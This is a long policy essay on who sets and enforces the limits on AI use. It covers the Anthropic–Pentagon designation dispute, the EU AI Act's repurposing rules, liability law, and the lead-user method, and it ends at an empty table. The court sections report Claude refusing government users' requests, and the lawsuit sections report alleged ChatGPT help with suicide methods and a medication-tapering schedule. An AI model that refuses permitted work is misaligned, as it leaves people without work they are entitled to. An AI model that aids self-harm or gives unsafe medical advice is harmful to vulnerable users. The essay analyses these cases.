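In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction for a new deployment and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" terms in every department contract for AI services.

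Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received it, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

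No American company had received this designation before, according to *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026). The government had reserved it for companies from hostile countries, such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

### The case for each side

The department argued that a vendor should not limit lawful military decisions. Voters can remove a president who uses the military badly, but they have no such control over a software company. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that it will work. Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. If that is accurate, it is a serious objection to Anthropic's terms, since an officer under attack can't wait for a company's approval.

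Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. But Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that uncertainty arises whenever the military depends on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

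Anthropic argued that a supplier may refuse uses it thinks its model is unfit for. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. He said the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail.

This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a technical judgement that could change as models improve. It also worried, on technical grounds, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user conducting surveillance intended. But its main objections to surveillance were that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Those are political and moral judgements, on which an AI company has no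 special expertise. It may still decline to take part, as any supplier may.

A use can be lawful even if the model is bad at it, so "all lawful uses" doesn't settle whether Claude is fit for a task. Anthropic knew more about how Claude had been trained, while the department knew more about its own operations and, together with cloud providers, tested each new model before approving it. That testing supports the department's claim that it could judge fitness for itself, but it also makes it harder to believe that the department had no way to check whether Anthropic had tampered with a model.

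### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. The two cases had opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
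| Interim decision | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main decision | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Next step | The government was likely to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's position. She also found that the company had been denied a fair chance to respond beforehand and that its designation as a supply chain risk was arbitrary. Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, she ruled, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Lin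 also struck down the order to military contractors and most of the steps agencies had taken to stop using Claude, but rejected a claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor. She did not rule that it had to accept the two bans, or that Anthropic could enforce them once Claude was deployed. Her March injunction had also left the department free to change suppliers (SiliconANGLE, *Judge issues block on Pentagon’s label of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). If the department had quietly ended its contract and bought another model, Anthropic would have lost the customer and would not have had most of the claims it won on.

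The D.C. Circuit considered a broader definition of risk, which covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote off switch for Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

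The majority also relied on Claude's past behaviour. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

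The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the department wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking a designation.

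The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a supplier can enforce a use restriction either, but its ruling makes such restrictions riskier. A model trained to refuse could interrupt a military operation, and the majority treated that ability as part of the risk. A contract clause that Anthropic can't monitor is unlikely to cause such an interruption, so a supplier that makes its restrictions more effective may give the government a better reason to exclude it. Keeping only the clause might not prevent exclusion, since the majority also counted the unresolved contract dispute against Anthropic.

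Neither case is necessarily over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling. The government had already appealed her March injunction, but both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the D.C. Circuit case as ongoing in November. By November 20, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. For now, Anthropic has beaten one designation and is still subject to the other.

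### What other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their guardrails for government users in unclassified settings, according to Urwin. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI also announced an agreement for classified work. It said the agreement ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely resemble the bans Anthropic had refused to drop.

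OpenAI said it would enforce these limits differently, by running its models only in the cloud, keeping control of its own safety software and involving staff with security clearances. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, argued that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language". If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has a chance that Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov to detect a breach and stop it.

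Cloud deployment probably does more to prevent autonomous weapons than to prevent surveillance. A drone that may lose its connection can't depend on a distant server, but an analyst searching Americans' messages can. To stop the analyst, OpenAI's staff would have to see enough of the work to recognise the surveillance, and then be willing to block a customer that had just punished another supplier. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was writing about a rival that had just won the business. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal.

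It is hard to explain why the department accepted these terms and rejected Anthropic's, because a supplier that controls safety software while its model is in use seems more able to interrupt an operation than one that has handed over a finished model. OpenAI's limits may be weaker in the contract than in its public description. Or the department may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public resistance, as Lin's ruling suggests. OpenAI's blog post can't settle this, because one party's summary doesn't establish what the contract allows in a disputed case.

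### Bargaining power

A customer has reason to accept a restriction if replacing the supplier would be worse than living with the restriction. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Replacing Claude was still inconvenient, because until then it had been the only model cleared for classified work. The department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and by early October it had stopped using them.

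One supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard if others will accept the work. Suppose four companies could supply a model, and each independently had a 70 percent chance of refusing a particular use. All four would refuse only about 24 percent of the time. In practice, their decisions aren't independent. Each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies, although a public refusal may also encourage others to refuse. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a petition asking their companies to adopt Anthropic's position.

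The supplier must also be able to afford the loss. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

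Refusing also benefited Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States shortly after the designation, according to Urwin. A large company with many other customers can survive such a dispute, but a start-up that depends on one government contract probably can't.

Having no competitors might not have protected Anthropic. An ordinary company that disliked Anthropic's terms would have had to negotiate or go without, but a government that can't replace a supplier may try to compel it, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. He never carried out the threat, so the courts did not rule on whether he could have used the Act to remove a use restriction.

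Anthropic's leverage also changed quickly as it released better models. In April, a few weeks after the designation, it announced a new model, Mythos, and offered government agencies access for cybersecurity work. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Some agencies evidently thought the model was worth using even while the government was still defending its claim that Anthropic could not be trusted.

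Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of any new contract that would have allowed the two banned uses. There is no evidence that the refusal reduced military surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons overall, and the department could turn to other models. The department also lost Claude for the many military uses Anthropic had been willing to support.

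## How the law treats intended purpose and changes of use

The Department of War could refuse Anthropic's two bans because they were contract terms, but a statute applies whether or not the people it covers agree to it. Legislators and courts also base duties on a product's intended purpose, so they must decide who sets that purpose and what follows when someone changes it.

Product regulation usually starts from the maker's stated purpose, because inspectors need something to test against. They can check whether a ladder holds a person's weight, but not whether it is safe for everything people might do with it. It also seems fair to hold makers to their own descriptions, since they design the product, write the instructions and earn the money. But a maker could then reduce its duties by describing the product very narrowly, so many product laws also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. For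 example, people stand on chairs and open paint tins with screwdrivers, and a maker may have to allow for this even if the instructions forbid it.

### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. An AI system is finished software, such as a chatbot, and the model is one part of it. A company is a "provider" under the Act if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

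The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the EU AI Act's definitions. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation, and any promotional material or statements, so an advertisement can help define it. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change either definition.

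Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. A system can qualify if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and law enforcement, or if it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, document their systems, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate and robust.

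Providers must consider foreseeable misuse when they manage risks, but only if their system is high-risk. If a provider's stated purpose alone determined whether its system was high-risk, a chatbot company would have no duty under these rules to assess how employers might misuse its product in hiring, however predictable that misuse was.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would partly close this gap. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system itself counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them.

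DLA Piper (2026) reads the Act differently, arguing that the user of a multi-purpose tool, not the company that supplies it, defines the intended purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention, although a user can become a provider by changing the purpose. A drawback of the Commission's reading is that a developer can easily respond by adding a clear exclusion to its terms and advertisements, which may not change what customers do. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

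The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

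Systems already in use before the rules apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A firm that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to a competitor that starts in December. Public authorities must instead comply by August 2030.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third condition covers repurposing most directly and doesn't require any technical change.

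A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also affect compliance or alter the assessed purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a case that probably qualifies. A retailer buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings.

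Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through a menu the vendor provides. Any of these could affect who gets an interview. How they are classified depends largely on how broadly the vendor defined the system's purpose in the original assessment, so the vendor has some choice over which later changes its customers must assess. A general chatbot usually has no such assessment to compare a change with.

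*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes Article 25 as ensuring that accountability follows control. This fits a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, but it fits a hosted chatbot less well because the developer still controls the model, its safeguards and its updates after a customer becomes the provider of a hiring tool.

### A chatbot that screens job applicants

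CERRE also considers a company that licenses a general chatbot and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template through an API, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not changed the chatbot, but filtering job applications is a high-risk use, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

It would have to carry out a conformity assessment and register the tool in an EU database. It could do the assessment itself, because the only Annex III systems that may need an outside body are certain biometric ones. If it ignored these duties, it could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

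The developer's duties depend on what it has said about such uses.

| What the developer says | What the developer owes | What the firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| The terms allow high-risk uses or don't mention them | Documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing; under the draft guidelines, possibly a provider's full duties for the chatbot | A provider's full duties for the hiring tool |
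| The terms and marketing both exclude high-risk uses | No duty to help under Article 25(2), though other duties to share information may remain | A provider's full duties, and it has also broken the developer's terms |
| The terms exclude high-risk uses but the marketing promotes the chatbot for hiring | Under the draft guidelines, a provider's full duties for the chatbot | Probably a provider's full duties for the tool it built |

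If the terms allow the use, the developer must cooperate closely with the firm. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. These would help a firm find out, for example, whether the model ranks identical CVs differently when the applicant's name changes.

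This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that does so anyway has to assess a model it did not build, possibly without the developer's test results. It also has a reason not to ask for them, because asking would reveal that it had broken the terms. An exclusion meant to prevent a risky use could therefore make that use more dangerous.

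Other provisions may help the firm. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of general-purpose models must give documentation, including the acceptable use policy, to companies that build the models into their own systems. This helps the policy reach at least the first company downstream, though some open-source models are exempt. Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. CERRE points out that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that ban high-risk uses, so it is unclear whether such a ban releases them from the requirement. The amended paragraph names AI models, and its open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, it could require the developer of an open-weight model to sign agreements with companies the developer does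 not know about.

Article 25 makes repurposing more expensive and determines who must do the safety work, but it doesn't forbid the firm to build the tool in any of these cases. Some firms will buy an assessed product instead, and others will test more carefully. The rule will have much less effect on firms that don't know about it or expect nobody to notice. CERRE finds no direct duty on a firm to tell the original provider what it has changed, and a provider with many API customers may be unable to find out for itself.

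### Employees who change the purpose themselves

A company might also give all its staff a general assistant, which someone in HR uses to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates' skills, and eventually to suggest a shortlist. CERRE considers it unclear when this becomes a high-risk use. There is similar uncertainty about university staff who use a chatbot to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark the exams by hand.

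CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft bans the use of its Copilot assistant for filtering applications, but an employee uses it for that anyway. The employer might then become a provider without knowing it, which the lawyer Scannell calls a potential "massive time bomb".

The employer can't necessarily avoid this by having a person make the final decision. Human involvement does not remove high-risk status under the draft guidelines, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a decision, but not those that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants on their personal history would probably not qualify.

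CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in where the threshold is set, gave support or input for this work. The concern is still reasonable, because if every employer whose staff used AI to summarise a CV had to carry out a conformity assessment, most would probably ignore the rule.

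Article 25 covers someone who changes a system's purpose, but with AI agents it can be hard to say who did. An agent with access to a company's files and email might start ranking job candidates as one step in a broader task, although nobody deployed it for hiring.

### The compute threshold for modified models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that contain them. Someone who fine-tunes such a model can become the provider of a new model, with duties of their own. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this happens only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such an effect when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

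Very few modifications come close to the threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a user fine-tunes all its weights on 100 million. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation in both cases, so the fine-tuning takes about 0.0007 percent of the computation used in the original training. To reach the threshold, the user would need about 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many.

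Freshfields, a law firm, explains that a fixed threshold applies if a modifier doesn't know how much computing power the developer used and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold. For those that do, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

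The threshold spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, as it was partly meant to. It identifies repurposing poorly, because turning a general model into a medical adviser or removing its refusals takes very little computing power. But the threshold determines only who is the provider of a model. A firm that spends $50 fine-tuning a model and uses the result to screen applicants still becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

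### A ban that includes foreseeable outcomes

The 2026 amendments also added a ban that depends less on what a provider says its system is for. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its purpose is to create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and creating such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification. It took effect on December 2, 2026.

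The provider of a general image generator can't satisfy this rule just by telling people not to make such images. The law's recitals include usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, alongside refusal training, filters and abuse detection, but the measures have to prevent the outcome or demonstrably make it less likely. Providers must also consider how people might get around the safeguards and respond when someone does. The standard for reasonable measures depends partly on how the provider releases the system, so the duties may be lighter for open-source releases.

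This comes much closer to preventing misuse than Article 25 does, because the provider has to change the product before anyone misuses it. A similar rule for hiring or medical advice would be difficult to write. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to create the banned images, while a chatbot that can't summarise a CV or discuss symptoms would be useless to many people.

A user who retrains an image generator specifically to produce such images may have made a significant technical modification, so the original provider would not necessarily be responsible. But the ban would then apply to the user if they put the modified system on the market for that purpose or used it to make the images.

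### Medical devices in the United States

American law defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. To determine what it calls objective intent, the FDA can consider labels, advertisements, sales staff's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A maker can't avoid regulation merely by printing "not a medical device" on a product it sells to hospitals for diagnosis.

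However, under a rule the FDA revised in 2021, a company's knowledge that health professionals use a device it markets for an unapproved purpose is not enough to show that the company intends that use. By the same logic, ChatGPT would not become a medical device just because millions of people ask it about their health each day. OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT for health questions could matter more, though offering to help people navigate the healthcare system differs from offering to diagnose them.

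Congress has also exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not patients, and must let those professionals review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software. It must not analyse medical images or signals.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman and colleagues tested whether general language models stay within limits like these. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 medical scenarios and instructions based on the FDA's criteria for software that is not a device. The models still readily produced device-like advice, particularly in emergencies, when they recommended specific diagnoses or treatments.

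The study used scripted scenarios to test two models that are now old, and it assessed the type of advice they gave rather than whether the advice would help or harm patients. But it shows a weakness in regulating by intent. Software sold to recommend emergency treatment is normally a medical device, while a general chatbot that gives the same recommendation may not be. A company that markets the chatbot to emergency departments would probably need authorisation. The intended-purpose test therefore restrains what companies sell and advertise much more than what people do with a general model.

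### Off-label prescribing

The FDA approves drugs for particular conditions and patients, but American doctors have long been legally free to prescribe them for others, which is called off-label prescribing. They can do this because the agency regulates products and generally leaves the practice of medicine to doctors and the states.

Off-label prescribing, the use of a drug outside its approval, is very common. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) used a national survey of American doctors to study 160 widely used drugs. They estimated that 21 percent of the drugs' use in 2001 was off-label, and that 73 percent of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. About 15 percent of all use was therefore both off-label and poorly supported.

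Off-label use can be good medicine. Children and people with rare diseases often have few approved treatments, and a company may see no profit in seeking approval for a new use of an old drug. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale and colleagues, 2016) covered about 46,000 primary-care patients in Quebec, where roughly 12 percent of prescriptions were off-label. Adverse events occurred at a rate of 19.7 per 10,000 person-months for off-label use and 12.5 for approved use. Where strong evidence supported an off-label use, the researchers found no significant increase in risk. The patients were not randomly assigned, so those with off-label prescriptions may have differed in other ways.

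American law is stricter with manufacturers than with doctors about off-label drug use. A company that promotes a drug for unapproved uses risks prosecution, although courts have given truthful promotion some protection as free speech. In 2004 Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million for promoting gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, for other conditions. Radley and colleagues estimated that 83 percent of gabapentin's use in 2001 was off-label.

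If AI follows the same pattern, rules on what developers may promote will leave a lot of unplanned use, much of it unsupported by good evidence. Doctors also face constraints that most AI users don't. They need a licence and can lose it, patients can sue them, and pharmacists and medical records provide some check on what they prescribe. A manager who repurposes a chatbot to rank job applicants may have no relevant training and no way of learning which good candidates the chatbot rejected. Off-label prescribing is therefore a better argument for letting qualified professionals depart from a stated purpose than for letting everyone do so.

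### Liability for modified products in Europe

Product liability law decides who pays after a product injures someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must generally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume either the defect or the causal link in some circumstances, such as when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

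Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant product safety rules, such as the AI Act. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also create or increase a hazard.

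If a start-up fine-tunes a commercial language model into an app that recommends insulin doses, and a wrong dose injures a user, the start-up will probably be liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product its modification did not affect. The original developer may also be liable if its model was already defective, in which case the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. This gives both companies a reason to test, but the developer might argue that nobody should expect a general model to be safe for calculating insulin doses.

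A ban in the developer's terms could support that argument but would not settle it. The directive does not let companies use a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which can include careless use and use by children. According to the directive's recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the injured person was also at fault, a court may reduce the compensation.

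The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data. It would not help a job applicant whom the screening tool rejected because of her ethnicity, since discrimination alone is not a ground for compensation. She would have to rely on employment and equality law, which apply to the employer regardless of the chatbot's terms.

### Raine v. OpenAI

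American courts are considering whether a user's breach of the terms of use can excuse a developer, as OpenAI argues in the Raine case. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help write a suicide note. They also alleged that OpenAI had designed the product to encourage emotional dependence, and that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one had intervened.

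OpenAI replied in November 2025 that he had broken several of its terms. These banned using ChatGPT for self-harm, using it under the age of 18 without a parent's consent, and getting around its safeguards. Users also agreed to use the service at their own risk. The company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it.

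These are the parties' claims, not findings by a court, and some raise difficult questions about what caused his death. The argument based on the terms is easier to assess. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, though less unusual misuse can still reduce the compensation. OpenAI's rules about self-harm would make it hard to show that a distressed teenager's use was unforeseeable. California law also generally allows minors to cancel contracts, and allows a minor's heirs to do so if the minor dies, which weakens any defence based on his agreement to the terms.

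If the family's account of the flagged messages is right, the policy failed mainly at the last of the four conditions, which is stopping the prohibited use. OpenAI had foreseen the use, had a rule that formally applied to the teenager, and had software that detected the breach, but it did not stop the conversations. Closing his account might not have been the right response when he was in danger, but the company could have ended a conversation or alerted someone. A court that accepted the terms as a defence would let developers rely on rules they had not enforced.

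The terms of use matter less to some other plaintiffs' claims. In the Florida State University case, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. Law360 reports that OpenAI denies it had a duty to give a warning that could have prevented it. The victims never agreed to the terms, so OpenAI can't argue that they broke them. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI could reply that she should not have relied on ChatGPT for medical advice, but according to her parents, the advice came from OpenAI's own product.

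## Predicting repurposing, and safeguards that do not rest on intended use

Developers have to judge which uses are foreseeable before they release a model, while they can still change it, whereas a court usually decides what a company should have foreseen after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers with a similar problem find lead users and study what they have already built. Developers can also use safeguards that work even when nobody has predicted a particular use.

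### The lead-user method, step by step

A conventional market researcher asks typical customers what they need and passes the answers to the company's engineers. Von Hippel points out that if a customer describes a device she has made to save time, the researcher will typically record only that customers want to save time. A lead-user project team instead looks for devices that users have made themselves.

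The team first chooses an important market trend, then looks for people at its leading edge by asking for referrals, a method von Hippel calls pyramiding. Someone with a strong interest in a subject usually knows of people who know more, so the team interviews one expert, asks who is further ahead, and repeats the process with the people named.

Referrals can lead to other fields where people face a more extreme version of the same problem. Aircraft are heavier than cars and land at higher speeds, and airports can't put salt or sand on an icy runway because salt damages the aircraft and the engines would suck in the sand. Aircraft therefore had antilock brakes before cars, and car makers adapted the idea. A car company that had consulted only racing teams would have learned that skilled drivers pump their brakes manually.

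The team then studies what several of these people have built and works out which features would be useful to others. Finally, it judges who will want the result next. One way is to ask ordinary users to compare it with existing products, as Urban and von Hippel did with circuit-board software. Another is to watch what people copy. Users of StataCorp's statistical software set up websites to share tests they had written, and the company's staff visited the sites and built their own versions of the popular tests.

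### The evaluation at 3M

The best evidence for the lead-user method comes from 3M, which makes products such as adhesive tape and medical supplies. Lilien, Morrison, Searls, Sonnack and von Hippel compared ideas from lead-user projects with ideas from conventional market research in the same five divisions. By May 2000 the divisions had completed seven lead-user projects and funded the ideas from five of them, along with 42 conventional ideas.

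3M forecast that lead-user ideas would average $146 million each in sales in their fifth year, compared with $18 million for conventional ideas. All five lead-user ideas were the basis for major new product lines, while 41 of the 42 conventional ideas improved or extended existing products. One lead-user team designed equipment that let telephone repair workers in remote places share sound, video and data with colleagues.

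The sales figures are management forecasts, and the products may have sold much better or worse than predicted. The researchers reduced all the forecasts by 25 percent because 3M had often been too optimistic. But an equal reduction for both groups doesn't correct for any extra optimism about the lead-user ideas, which were more novel and so probably harder to forecast. 3M also didn't assign projects to the two methods at random, and von Hippel and Sonnack had helped develop the method they were evaluating.

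The difference in the kinds of ideas the teams found is more convincing than the difference in dollars. The lead-user teams found whole product lines, which the divisions' usual research had almost never produced. A developer trying to anticipate repurposing also needs ideas that its usual research would miss, because its own staff will already have thought of the obvious uses.

### Searching the web for adaptations

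A traditional lead-user project takes about four people four months. Kaulartz and von Hippel (2018), in *Quick identification of lead user innovations via semantic analysis of web postings*, estimated that one or two people could do the work in a week by searching public websites. They tested the idea on kiteboarding.

They collected 234,017 posts from 9,617 websites. Software narrowed these to 6,065 posts about inventing or solving problems, and then to 453 in which people described their own work. An expert read these and identified 26 innovations, although one device seems to appear twice in the published list. At least 12 of the innovations had become commercial products by the time of the study.

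The posts also gave some warning of wider interest. Discussion of an electric board that needs no kite first rose sharply in late 2015, while Google searches for it didn't start to rise until early 2017. The exact delay is doubtful, because the researchers' list dates the first mention of the board to 2017. They also searched almost 20 years of posts in hindsight. A harder test would be to pick innovations from one year's posts and then wait to see which spread.

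The work still needed someone who knew the sport. When the data analyst tried to interpret posts alone, experts repeatedly said the conclusions were completely wrong. Von Hippel and Kaulartz later published the approach in *Next-generation consumer innovation search* (*Research Policy*, 2021).

Language models may further reduce the work of finding lead users. Luo, Liu and Cui (2025), in *Identifying Lead Users on Social Media to Foster Digital Innovation*, used one to score Reddit users' writing for the traits of a lead user, combined the scores with behavioral data, and concluded that the approach was feasible. Before relying on it, a developer would need to know how often the system misclassifies talkative enthusiasts as inventors, and whether other people later adopt what the inventors have made.

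*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests that companies use AI to collect information about needs from real users instead of asking a language model to imagine what users will do, even though the latter would be quicker still. That seems wise for predicting repurposing, because the developer needs facts about people's circumstances that it doesn't already have.

### Using the method to decide how to release a model

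Von Hippel and his colleagues designed these methods to find products worth selling. Using them to decide how to release an AI model is an extrapolation and requires some changes. A company looking for products can stop once it has enough good ideas, but a safety team has to keep looking for harmful ones. The team should also keep some results that a product team would discard, such as devices that are just cheaper copies of existing products. Kaulartz and von Hippel left those out, but a cheap copy of a harmful tool may be the version that spreads.

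*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends a modest version of this. It advises developers of specialised open models to consider reviewing public forums and code repositories for misuse and unintended uses. That monitoring starts after release, but a developer could learn something before release by studying how people have adapted its previous model or a competitor's.

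In an invented example, a developer plans to release an open-weight speech model that runs on a phone and can tell speakers apart. The trend is toward transcription cheap enough to leave running all day. The team starts with people who already transcribe a lot, such as deaf people who use live captions, doctors, journalists and call-centre managers, and asks each of them who takes transcription further. Some referrals lead to court reporters, who need an almost perfect record. The team also searches code repositories and forums such as r/LocalLLaMA, and finds three adaptations of earlier models.

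| Adaptation found | Likely adopters within two years | Main harm | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
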